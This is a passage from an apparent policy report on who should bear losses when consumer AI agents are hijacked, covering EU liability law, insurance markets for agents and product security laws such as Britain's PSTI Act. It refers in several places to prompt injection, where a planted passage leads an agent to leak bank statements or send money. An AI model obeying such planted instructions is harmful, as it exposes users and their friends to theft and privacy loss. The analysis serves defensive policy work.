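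The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose evidence, which could include the agent's logs. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the loss, if the victim shows that this is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The vendor can try to disprove whatever the court presumes.

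These rules would help users of hijacked agents a great deal if they covered more kinds of loss. The directive compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or violations of privacy on their own. A user whose agent deletes family photos can claim the cost of recovering them, but a user whose agent sends a bank statement to a criminal, or £600 to a stranger, can't claim for that under the directive.

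A leak could lead to a claim under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lets people seek compensation for financial loss and distress. In a 2023 case about hacked Bulgarian tax records, the EU's highest court ruled that the organisation holding the data has to prove its security was appropriate, and that fear of misuse can count as harm. The user's friends could also bring a claim, since the GDPR protects people who never signed up for the agent.

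The directive takes effect through national laws, which EU countries must pass by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't rely on the directive in a claim against a private company. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the laws that countries have reported.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, to make it easier to prove that an AI developer's fault caused a loss. Each country would still have decided which losses count, so the directive could have helped more with purely financial losses in France, which generally compensates them, than in Germany, which generally doesn't. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

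### The argument over tort law

Tort law lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm even from someone they have no contract with. Weil would make it the main way of governing AI, and was replying to three writers who wanted it mostly to fill gaps until regulation arrived. Weil argues that making developers pay for the harm they cause removes the externality directly. A regulator has to guess which precautions are worth their cost, but a company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a strong incentive to work it out.

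Weil is thinking mainly of catastrophes, and his argument fits small losses less well. He prefers a tax for climate change, where nobody can trace a particular harm to a particular emission, and liability for AI, where he expects harms to be more concentrated and easier to trace. But losses from hijacked agents are often small, scattered and hard to trace. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that liability works poorly when the chain of causes is long or the developer has few assets in the country where the harm occurs. By that reasoning, liability would work better against an agent that wiped a hospital's records than against one that cost thousands of people a few hundred dollars each.

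Courts could make up for missing claims by increasing awards. If only one victim in ten wins, an award of $10,000 for each $1,000 of harm would make the vendor's expected cost equal to the harm. Weil proposes punitive damages for a related purpose, to make developers pay for having risked a catastrophe that didn't happen. But he notes that American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to award a large multiple of the actual loss. Group claims are more realistic. The EU lets approved consumer organisations sue for many people at once, but OpenAI's American terms rule out class actions.

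The usual objection to strict liability is that it would slow innovation. Hyperdimensional attributes software's growth partly to its freedom from liability, and warns that lawsuits could bring that growth to "a dramatic halt". Weil answers that strict liability discourages a product only when its risks exceed its benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful research directly. The cost may also be small. In the invented example, paying $1,000 for each of the 2,000 remaining incidents would cost 20 cents per user per year. Real attacks could be far more common, and legal fees would add to the cost, but a product that couldn't survive a charge of a few dollars per user probably isn't worth much to its users.

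Hyperdimensional doubts that AI should keep software's protection from liability forever, but prefers contracts to lawsuits. In its proposal, AI systems negotiate how a vendor and a business customer share each risk, and the vendor gets protection from tort claims in return. Consumers can't negotiate, but a vendor could offer them a simple guarantee to refund up to $1,000 lost to prompt injection. In the example, this would cost a vendor 20 cents per user with the safeguard and a dollar without it. The guarantee would signal quality, as a long warranty does. It would work only if the vendor honoured claims that were hard to prove, and it wouldn't cover losses to the user's friends.

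Making vendors pay for all of users' losses could also distort how they protect users. *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam 2015) models a software company that can spend money on preventing attacks or on finding flaws before hackers do. Once the company announces a flaw, expert users can make the effort to protect themselves. A company liable for all the damage pays less when they do, but it ignores the effort they put in. It therefore spends too much on finding flaws and too little on preventing attacks. An agent vendor could similarly rely too much on users' effort by asking them to approve every purchase.

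Lam finds that a minimum security standard combined with liability for part of the damage gives the best result. The model has a single vendor and no prices, so it can't show how liability would affect competition between agents.

No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. A start-up with $1 million in the bank might take the same risks whether it faced $1 million in claims or $10 million. Weil therefore proposes that legislators require developers of potentially dangerous AI to carry liability insurance.

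## Insurance

An insurer can charge a start-up that has $1 million in the bank for the risk of much larger claims, because it collects the premium before anything goes wrong. If the premium falls when the start-up makes its agent more secure, the start-up has a reason to improve security that the prospect of bankruptcy didn't give it.

For this to work, the insurer has to estimate how often a customer will suffer losses and how large they will be, and set a price to match. It can charge less to customers with good safeguards and turn away those without basic ones, but it has to check that the safeguards are in place. When a customer makes a claim, the insurer can find out what went wrong and adjust the next year's prices and requirements.

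American anaesthetists offer an encouraging precedent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how malpractice insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society began pooling confidential claims data to work out what was killing patients. The society promoted safer practices, and anaesthetists who adopted them paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Devices that monitor the oxygen in a patient's blood also spread in those years, so it's hard to say how much of the fall the insurers caused. The insurers also had advantages that an insurer of AI agents would lack. Deaths in surgery rarely go unnoticed, and no criminals were trying to get around the new practices.

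### When a premium changes behaviour

Suppose the vendor in the earlier invented example has to pay victims the full $1,000 for every incident. Without the $2 million safeguard, it has 10,000 incidents a year and owes $10 million. With the safeguard, it has 2,000 and owes $2 million. An insurer that adds 20% for its costs and profit would charge $12 million without the safeguard and $2.4 million with it. Spending $2 million on the safeguard would therefore cut the vendor's premium by $9.6 million.

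Now suppose that victims recover an average of only $20 per incident, because vendors' terms and the law leave users with few claims worth making. The premium would be $240,000 without the safeguard and $48,000 with it. The safeguard would save $192,000 in premiums and preserve $400,000 in subscriptions, but no vendor would spend $2 million to gain $592,000. Liability insurance premiums reflect only the liability that the law creates.

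Insurance can also make a vendor less careful. If the insurer can't tell whether the vendor has the safeguard, it has to charge the same premium either way. An uninsured vendor that owed $1,000 per incident would buy the safeguard. Once an insurer pays the victims, the safeguard saves the vendor only the $400,000 in subscriptions, so the vendor doesn't buy it. This is called moral hazard, and the usual remedy is a deductible, where the policyholder pays the first part of each claim. With a deductible of $250, the safeguard would save the vendor 8,000 × ($250 + $50), or $2.4 million, which would again be enough to justify buying it.

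| What the vendor owes and who pays | What the safeguard saves the vendor | Does it buy the safeguard for $2 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per incident, no insurance | $8.4 million | Yes |
| $1,000, insured, lower premium with the safeguard | $10 million | Yes |
| $1,000, insured, same premium either way | $0.4 million | No |
| $1,000, insured, same premium, $250 deductible | $2.4 million | Yes |
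| $20, insured, lower premium with the safeguard | $0.6 million | No |

An insurer can also raise the premium after a bad year. That gives the vendor some reason to take care even if the insurer never inspects anything, as long as the vendor expects to need cover again.

### Two decades of cyber insurance

Insurers have sold cyber insurance, which covers businesses against losses from hacking, since the late 1990s. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that this insurance did little to reduce policyholders' risk, and that insurers will have even more trouble with many kinds of AI.

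Cyber insurers had little data to start with. American organisations had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, so early policies mostly covered breaches. Insurers gradually built up records of their own claims, but attackers kept changing their methods. A survey by New York's financial regulator found that between early 2018 and late 2019 the number of ransomware claims rose by 180% and the average cost of a claim by 150%, which multiplied the total cost by seven. Insurers hadn't anticipated the surge, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response.

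Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which might establish that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry. The company's security made little difference to the price, as in the third row of the table. Insurers could have inspected their customers more closely, but brokers and clients disliked intrusive checks, and a competitor would be willing to skip them.

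Insurers' own lawyers can make it harder for insurers to learn which safeguards work. After an attack, the insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation, and they may not want anyone to write down which safeguards were missing, because a plaintiff could use the document in court. As a result, the insurer's claims files don't reliably show which safeguards were in place when an attack succeeded. Even an insurer with thousands of claims may know how much it paid on each one but not what would have prevented the attack.

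Insurers eventually agreed on a few safeguards, above all multi-factor authentication. After the ransomware losses, many refused to cover companies that didn't use it. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout (2026) takes this consensus as proof that insurers can find safeguards that last. Trout adds that many insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire.

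The safeguard itself works well against stolen passwords. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that it cut the risk of a stranger taking over a business account by about 99%. Whether insurers' demands reduced losses is much harder to show. According to the rating agency Fitch, American insurers' losses on stand-alone cyber policies averaged 42% of premiums from 2015 to 2019, reached 73% in 2020 and fell back to about 45% in 2022. But the higher premiums could explain the whole fall, since doubling every premium would have cut 73% to about 37% even if losses had stayed the same.

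Ransom payments also don't clearly show whether the new requirements worked. The research firm Chainalysis initially counted $766 million in 2021 and $457 million in 2022, but the total passed $1 billion in 2023. The drop in 2022 may partly reflect Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which disrupted some of the gangs, and many victims had no insurance. Among businesses in general, the share requiring a second proof of identity rose slowly, from 37% in 2022 to 40% in 2025, according to the British government's annual survey.

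Insurers very probably spread multi-factor authentication among their own customers, because a company that can't renew its policy without a safeguard has a strong reason to install it. Comparing insured companies with similar uninsured ones, before and after the requirement, would show how much it increased adoption. Trout and colleagues think that insurers could have limited the surge in ransomware if they had imposed strict requirements sooner, but competition for customers discouraged this while claims were low.

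Even then, some insurers checked only when a customer filed a claim. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers said this protected only the firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy. Cases like this probably make other customers fill in their application forms more carefully, but the check came too late to prevent the attack.

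Multi-factor authentication was already old and well understood when insurers began to demand it, so they helped spread a remedy without having to discover it. Insurers of AI agents can't demand an equally reliable remedy for prompt injection, because none exists.

### Have insurers changed consumer products?

Cyber insurers' requirements mostly concern a policyholder's own computers. If an insurer makes a camera company protect its employees' logins, the company will be harder to hack, but the cameras it sells may be no safer.

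Schwarcz and Wolff give no example of an insurer changing the design of a consumer IoT device, a browser extension or an Android app. They write about business policyholders, so such cases may exist, but there are good reasons to expect few. Many extension developers earn nothing from their work and have no reason to insure it. A device maker that owes its customers little after a hack will make few claims, so its insurer has little to gain from a more secure device.

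Car theft shows how insurers might influence a consumer product. Millions of Hyundai and Kia cars sold in the United States lacked an electronic immobiliser, and online videos showed people how to start them with a USB plug. By January 2023, the large insurers State Farm and Progressive were refusing to write new policies for some of these cars in some cities. In February, Hyundai and Kia began offering free software to block this method. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which insurers fund, later found that cars with the software had about half as many theft claims as similar cars without it.

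The insurers' refusals can't have been the only cause of the repair, because the makers must have started on the software earlier, and they also faced lawsuits and angry city governments. But the insurers had a direct interest in the repair, since they paid whenever a customer's car was stolen. A household insurer that covered online fraud could similarly charge less to customers who used a secure agent, or refuse to cover an agent that made payments without asking. It would need to know which agents were secure and which of its claims involved an agent.

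### Insurers write AI out of ordinary policies

Until recently, most business policies neither mentioned AI nor excluded it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers ended up paying for hacks under policies they had never priced to cover them. Insurers responded by adding exclusions and then selling separate cyber policies.

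Insurers are now doing the same with AI, but faster. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined broadly enough to include an agent. By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and others had filed to use this or similar wording (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). A review of state filings found 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states. These are records of filings, so they don't show how many businesses have lost cover.

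These exclusions matter less for hijacked agents than they seem to, because general liability policies mainly cover bodily injury, property damage, and wrongs such as libel. They normally don't cover an emptied bank account, whether or not AI was involved. A business would instead turn to its cyber or professional liability policies, which often still don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that insurers are split on whether such policies cover AI and that the lack of explicit wording could lead to disputes. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was under policies that don't mention AI.

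Brokers dislike the exclusions. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). But an exclusion can improve security, because a solvent business that has to bear its own losses has more reason to choose a secure agent than one whose insurer pays without asking about the agent. This isn't true of a small firm that would go bankrupt instead of covering its losses.

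### Who buys AI cover, and what insurers test

Specialist policies are beginning to fill the gap, with limits of up to $50 million. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched a stand-alone policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use agents, according to Rosanes (2026), *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*. Erin Kenneally says in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies haven't bought AI-specific cover. Her company sells underwriters evidence about AI risk, so she has an interest in the market growing.

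The best-known insured agents belong to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. ElevenLabs (2026) announced in February that it was the first company with a policy backed by AIUC-1, a security and safety standard for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, wrote the standard and sells insurance linked to it. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that certification tests an AI system with more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, including prompt injections, and that the policy covers agents ElevenLabs' customers deploy. Those customers are mostly businesses that use the agents for sales, scheduling and customer support.

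This is a more demanding check than a questionnaire. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other AI standards and find that only AIUC-1 requires an agent to reach set scores, in tests repeated every quarter. The international standard ISO 42001 requires a company to test for reliability but sets no score to reach. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC, which they disclose beside the comparison. They also acknowledge that AIUC-1 is burdensome and changes often. It covers agents in businesses and has no requirements for the companies that supply the underlying models.

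Insurers offer much less to consumers. Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026) describes a British policy for household robots that covers theft, damage, malfunctions and liability. The policy doesn't cover software agents. Some home insurers sell cover for online fraud. This may compensate a victim, but it puts no pressure on the agent's vendor unless the insurer treats some agents differently from others.

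In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist), AIUC's founders argue that insurance rewards security through sales, because small AI vendors need insurance to win business contracts and need safeguards to get insurance. Large vendors can promise to cover customers' losses themselves. In 2023, Microsoft offered to protect business customers from copyright claims over its AI's output, and its competitors did the same within months. This shows how quickly a promise can spread once buyers ask for it, but not whether the products infringed copyright less often. Consumers, however, rarely ask agent vendors for proof of insurance.

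The founders also give insurers too much credit in their history. They say that the highway safety institute insurers set up in 1959 contributed to a 90% fall in American road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. The rate had already fallen by about three quarters between the early 1920s and 1959. The institute may well have saved many lives, but it can't have caused most of the 90% fall.

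### Trout's model of good regulation by insurance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes a more careful case. Trout now works for AIUC, but did the research before joining and without its money. The paper's model starts with how much care a firm would take without insurance. Market failures may already have pushed this below what is best for society, since firms may lack the money to pay for the harm they cause, rush to beat competitors, know more than their customers, or be overconfident. Buying insurance reduces care further through moral hazard, while the insurer's inspections, conditions and discounts increase it. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the increase is larger than the reduction.

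Insurers can help more when the original market failure is worse. Whether they do depends on the kind of policyholder, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market works. Trout finds the most potential in catastrophes that harm people outside the transaction, and much less in small risks and in accidents that harm a product's own customers. Customers can avoid a dangerous product, so its maker already has some reason to take care.

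Insurers probably have more to correct with consumer agents than Trout's general finding implies, though small and hidden losses would also make their job harder. On this model, insurance has little to add because most losses from hijacked consumer agents would be small and would fall on the vendor's own customers. But that conclusion depends on customers noticing and avoiding insecure agents, and the evidence from permission screens and past breaches suggests that they often don't. It also doesn't apply to people who aren't customers, such as a user's friends whose letters an agent leaks.

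Trout accepts Schwarcz and Wolff's point that fast-changing risks are hard to price, but is somewhat hopeful because insurers can cheaply attack a working AI system to test it, which they couldn't do with a nuclear power plant, and because AI failures involve an intelligent opponent less often than hacking does. Agents can be tested cheaply, as AIUC-1 shows, but the second reason doesn't apply to prompt injection, which always involves an attacker who can study the defences. Trout and colleagues also expect that insurers will always struggle with criminal misuse of AI.

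Trout also argues that rough pricing is better than none, because even a premium based only on a company's size and how widely it deploys its AI makes reckless expansion more expensive. Such a premium would give an agent vendor a reason to sign up fewer users, but not to protect its existing ones.

The largest vendors may never deal with an outside insurer. Google and Microsoft cover some of their risks through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their own parent company. A captive has little independence from its parent, so it can't easily demand a safer agent. By contrast, Trout reports that insurers wouldn't sell OpenAI and Anthropic enough cover for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against them.

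### One model, many victims

Insurance works best when customers' losses are unrelated. Suppose 1,000 businesses use agents, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. The insurer expects to pay $1 million a year, and will pay more than $2 million in fewer than one year in a hundred. Now suppose all the agents run on the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw hits every business at once. The expected cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 million in a bad one.

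Selling more policies doesn't solve this. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show that as the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

q(1 − q)(S − I)²,

where q is the probability of a shared failure, S is the average loss per policy when one happens, and I is the average loss when it doesn't. In the example, q is 0.01, S is $100,000 and I is zero. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about $10,000 per policy, ten times the expected loss. With independent losses it would shrink towards zero. The insurer therefore has to hold far more money in reserve, and charge for it.

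Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer of a consumer agent vendor faces even more concentrated risk, because millions of the vendor's users have the same agent. A planted passage that works on one copy may well work on many others. If 1% of 10 million users lost $1,000 each, losses would total $100 million, twice the largest coverage limit now on offer.

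Trout and colleagues point out that developers usually fix flaws quickly, and that many businesses keep a second company's model as a backup. Quick fixes limit the number of victims. A backup keeps a business running when its main model fails, but it can't retrieve bank statements that the agent has already sent to a criminal.

Insurers currently protect themselves by setting low coverage limits and excluding losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. The report by Trout and colleagues recommends this exclusion as the most workable approach for now. But a business whose agent obeys a planted instruction may then have to prove that its own settings, rather than the model, were at fault. Without detailed logs, it may be impossible to establish which was at fault.

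The policy also has to define what counts as a single loss. If one planted passage hijacks 10,000 agents and the policy counts 10,000 losses, the vendor in the earlier example pays its $250 deductible 10,000 times, or $2.5 million. If the policy counts one loss, the vendor pays $250, and the deductible gives it little reason to buy the safeguard. After the 2001 attacks on the Twin Towers, insurers fought in court over billions of dollars that depended on whether the attacks were one event or two.

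Xu and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose agent isn't insurable by itself, because the same model might tidy a test file for one customer and move money for another. They would insure an agent only in a defined role with limited permissions, and base the price on records of its actions. In a simulated set of customers, this reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. They found that accurate prices didn't reduce the worst losses, which fell only when the system used the same records to stop or review risky actions beforehand. A household agent that answers mail, shops and deals with the phone company has a much broader role than the ones they would insure, although an insurer could cover just its purchases.

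### Compulsory insurance

Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that compulsory liability insurance would work better than the approach in the FRONTIER Act. That bill, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed private auditors. Weil expects the auditors to compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that approved a dangerous developer, by contrast, would have to pay for the resulting harm. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and make sure insurers could pay, but it wouldn't need to judge which models were safe.

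Cyber insurance gives this argument some support but also shows its weakness. Insurers had their own money at risk throughout, yet for years they kept their checks light to avoid losing customers. They became strict only after ransomware had cost them heavily. An insurer of agents might likewise compete on convenience and tighten its checks only after the first wave of claims, when the early victims had already been harmed.

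Weil concedes that premiums won't reflect the most extreme catastrophes, since an insurer would go bankrupt before paying for them. He suggests making all the leading developers share the cost of such a catastrophe if any one of them causes it, with the government as a backstop. Trout thinks catastrophes are where insurance could do the most good, if the leading developers formed a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Each would then have a reason to watch the others. Trout would design any mandate around catastrophic risks rather than routine ones, and would not let developers use pure captives to meet it.

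Neither proposal is mainly about hijacked consumer agents. Routine losses from these agents should be easier to insure than catastrophes, because there could be enough such losses for insurers to learn from. But insurers can learn only from losses that somebody notices and reports. Schwarcz and Wolff would therefore start by requiring AI companies to report risks and incidents, which Trout also supports. They argue that cyber insurers could have had such data twenty years ago if governments hadn't assumed that the private sector would collect it.

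For an insurance mandate to work, vendors would also need to face substantial liability. As long as vendors' terms cap what users can claim, a vendor could meet the requirement with a cheap policy, and its insurer would have little reason to spend money testing the agent.

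## Product security laws

A product security law sets requirements that a product has to meet before anyone may sell it. Unlike liability, it doesn't depend on victims tracing their losses. A regulator can fine a vendor for leaving out a required safeguard even if nobody knows whose bank statements leaked. The safeguards it requires protect the user's friends as well as the user.

In the earlier invented example, a $2 million safeguard saved the vendor only $400,000 in subscriptions, so buying it would make financial sense only if it also cut expected fines by $1.6 million a year. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act allows fines of up to 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover. The vendor takes in $2.4 billion a year if all its users subscribe, so it could face a fine of $60 million. The safeguard would have to make that fine about 2.7 percentage points less likely each year. This also requires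 that the law cover the agent and that the regulator can tell when the safeguard is missing.

### From Mirai to the Cyber Resilience Act

Laws of this kind for consumer devices were strongly influenced by Mirai, a program that three young Americans wrote in 2016 to take over cameras, video recorders and routers. It scanned the internet for such devices and tried about 60 factory-set combinations of username and password. Many owners had never changed these, and on some devices they couldn't. At its peak Mirai controlled a network, or botnet, of about 600,000 devices.

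The botnet's operators used it to swamp websites with traffic. In September they knocked the security journalist Brian Krebs's site offline. In October, after one of its creators had published the code, somebody used it to attack Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many Americans couldn't reach Twitter, Netflix or Reddit for much of the day. The cameras' owners lost very little. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley later estimated that the attack on Krebs cost owners about $13.50 per device in electricity and data, which few would have noticed. This was the externality Varian had described in 2000, on a much larger scale.

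Britain started with a voluntary code, publishing 13 guidelines for makers of IoT devices in 2018, according to *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the British technology ministry (DSIT). The first three were to stop using shared default passwords, give researchers a way to report flaws, and keep software up to date. The code became the basis for a European standard in 2020.

California also passed a law in 2018 that requires connected devices to have "reasonable" security features. It took effect in January 2020. A device that people can log into from outside the home meets this requirement if its password is unique or if the owner has to set a new one before using the device. Only public officials can enforce the law, so an owner with a hacked camera can't sue under it.

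Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act (PSTI Act) took effect on 29 April 2024. It bans default passwords that are shared or easy to guess. Makers must also say how to report a flaw, when the person reporting it will hear back, and how long the product will get security updates, though they can choose that period. Importers and retailers have duties too, and the maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* reports criticism that only three of 13 recommendations had become law.

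The Cyber Resilience Act is far broader, covering most hardware and software sold in the EU. Makers must assess the risks, ship products with secure default settings and fix flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, makers have had to report certain attacks since 11 September 2026, and the rest of the law applies from 11 December 2027.

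### Disclosure policies before and after the British law

Every year since 2018, the research firm Copper Horse has checked whether makers of popular consumer devices have a vulnerability disclosure policy. The table shows the results, from Panesar and colleagues, alongside a straight line fitted to the first five years.

| Year | Makers with a policy | Straight line from 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
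| 2018 | 9.7% | 9.5% |
| 2019 | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| 2020 | 18.9% | 18.1% |
| 2021 | 21.6% | 22.4% |
| 2022 | 27.1% | 26.7% |
| 2023 | 24.0% | 31.1% |
| 2024 | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| 2025 | 40.5% | 39.7% |

The share has quadrupled, but it was already rising by 4.3 percentage points a year before the British law took effect. In 2022, Copper Horse projected that it would reach just under 40% in 2025. On this evidence, the law added less than one percentage point.

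That conclusion depends on which makers are in the sample. In 2023 the researchers expanded it from 332 makers to 446, and the share with a policy fell because the added makers were less likely to have one. From that lower base, they predicted less than 35% for 2025, but the actual figure was more than five points higher. The sample changed little between 2023 and 2024, yet the number of makers with a policy rose from 107 to 163, the largest rise in the series. Neve and Rogers (2024), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, describe several makers that were clearly responding to the law. Casio had no way to report flaws in 2023 but had a page titled "PSTI Report a Vulnerability" a year later.

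The British law also requires makers to say when a researcher will get a reply, which many older policies left out.

| Makers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with response times | 42 | 97 | 136 |
| Policy without response times | 65 | 66 | 63 |
| No policy | 339 | 295 | 292 |

All the net growth since 2023 has been in policies that include response times. If makers had been adopting policies at their usual pace, some of the growth should have been in policies without them. The British Act very probably changed what makers published, though they may have copied the wording from each other or begun preparing for the EU's law. The Act probably also led some makers to publish a policy sooner.

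The regional differences fit this explanation. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of makers with a policy rose from 19% to 40% among those headquartered in Europe, from 29% to 38% in North America, and from 25% to 34% in Asia. But the British law applies to anyone who sells in Britain, so grouping makers by headquarters doesn't separate those it applies to from those it doesn't.

### British, European and American shops

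Shops allow a more direct comparison, because only retailers in Britain had to obey the new law. Copper Horse looked up the makers of popular connected products in each shop and counted how many had a policy. It counted a maker once for each shop that stocked its products.

| Shops | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 23 of 41 (56%) | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| EU | 38 of 67 (57%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
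| American | 22 of 58 (38%) | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

British and EU shops were level in 2023. Over the next year the British share rose by 17 points and the EU share by 5, but part of that gap of about 12 points arose because the researchers doubled the number of British shops from three to six. In the original three (Amazon UK, Currys and John Lewis), the share rose from 56% to 69%, about 8 points more than in the EU shops. With a few dozen makers in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance rather than the law.

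In 2025 the American share rose by 32 percentage points, although the United States had no such national law. This is probably partly because the researchers began checking at most 15 makers per shop. At Walmart, they found policies at 28% of 29 makers in 2024 and at 73% of 15 makers in 2025. If the most popular products come from better-known companies, the new limit would raise the share even if no maker had changed anything.

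American shoppers may also have benefited from the British law, because a maker that publishes a policy for its British customers usually puts it on a website that anyone can read. If so, the products sold in American shops aren't evidence of what would have happened without the law.

Even in Britain, the makers of 11 of the 81 entries had no policy more than a year after the law began requiring one. Every maker checked at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a policy, compared with 9 of 15 at Amazon UK. The consumer group Which? had called for the law to cover online marketplaces, where outside sellers list their own goods. DSIT found that 88% of the brands in its study used such marketplaces.

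### Passwords and enforcement

DSIT's researchers tried to find out how many makers already met the requirements before the law took effect. Of the 394 makers they identified, 33 answered a survey between November 2023 and April 2024. Seventeen of those (52%) said all their products met the password rule, 19 said they offered a way to report flaws for all products, and 9 said they stated an update period for all of them.

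These figures probably make the industry look better than it is, since some companies refused to take part for fear of admitting that they didn't comply. When the researchers checked 70 makers' public information, they found a way to report flaws for only 24 (34%), compared with 58% in the survey. The survey gives a rough baseline, but measuring what changed would require a similar survey after April 2024.

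More recent evidence on passwords is encouraging. Van Harten and colleagues found no shared default password on six bestselling devices on sale in the Netherlands in January 2025. The only factory-set password they found was a printer's PIN, which differed on every unit. The EU's new law didn't yet apply, so the makers had either changed their products for other reasons or were selling the same ones everywhere. Six bestsellers from companies such as Amazon and HP are also weak evidence about the obscure cameras and video recorders that Mirai attacked.

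Better passwords haven't ended botnets. In 2025 the Aisuru botnet, based on Mirai's published code, launched attacks of nearly 30 terabits per second, almost fifty times the size of the attack on Krebs. Its operators exploited software flaws and at one point hacked a router maker's update server, methods that a ban on default passwords doesn't prevent.

Britain has enforced its law gently so far. The *Delivery Report 2025/26* from OPSS, the country's product safety regulator, describes more than 100 product assessments and checks on over 200 disclosure policies that year. Where OPSS found problems, it supported "corrective action", and the report's account of this work mentions no fines. Many makers evidently complied anyway, perhaps because the requirements were cheap to meet and retailers didn't want to stock illegal products. Starting gently may be less effective for a requirement that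 costs millions to meet.

The government began an interim review of the Act in 2026. TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026) announced an August meeting where businesses could discuss costs, support, effects on consumers and how Britain should respond to the EU's law. Businesses can describe the costs well, but they are poorly placed to judge whether fewer devices get hacked. The review could test that by comparing infection rates for the same kinds of device in British homes and in homes elsewhere, before and after April 2024.

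### Did the law lengthen phone updates?

Phones are a second case where the improvement itself is easy to measure. A phone that no longer gets security updates becomes steadily easier to hack. Makers of Android phones used to stop providing updates after two or three years, but now promise them for much longer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | Google and the chipmaker Qualcomm announce changes that make long support cheaper |
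| February 2021 | Samsung promises four years of security updates |
| October 2021 | Google promises five years for the Pixel 6 |
| February 2022 | Samsung promises five years for its leading phones |
| August 2022 | European Commission publishes draft rules on phone updates |
| June 2023 | EU adopts the rules |
| October 2023 | Google promises seven years for the Pixel 8 |
| January 2024 | Samsung promises seven years for the Galaxy S24 |
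| June 2025 | EU rules take effect |

Phone makers made the five-year promises before the Commission published its draft. They may have been anticipating a rule, since they knew the Commission was working on the subject and Germany had publicly called for seven years of updates in September 2021. But they also had commercial reasons, because Apple had long provided updates for more years than its competitors, and the work with Qualcomm had lowered the cost of catching up.

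The seven-year promises look more like anticipation of the EU rule. The rule requires five years of updates after the maker stops selling a model, so a phone that stays on sale for two years needs about seven years of updates from launch. Google made its promise four months after the EU adopted the rule. Still, makers advertised the seven years heavily and offered them worldwide, which the rule didn't require.

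Cheaper phones help to separate the effect of competition from that of the law. Makers compete over updates mostly on expensive phones, whose buyers expect them to last, whereas the EU rule covers nearly all phones. In late 2024, months before the rule took effect, Samsung promised six years of updates for the Galaxy A16, which cost about $200, up from five years for its predecessor. The law probably did more for buyers of phones like this than for buyers of a Pixel. The rule may be weaker than it looks, though, because a maker could argue that the wording requires it to provide updates for five years only if it produces any.

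Britain's rule requires manufacturers only to disclose the minimum time they will provide security updates. To comply, Apple stated five years for the iPhone 15 Pro Max, although it has usually supported its phones for longer. The rule gave buyers a written promise they hadn't had before, but it gave Apple no reason to promise the longer support it was likely to provide.

### Which laws cover consumer agents

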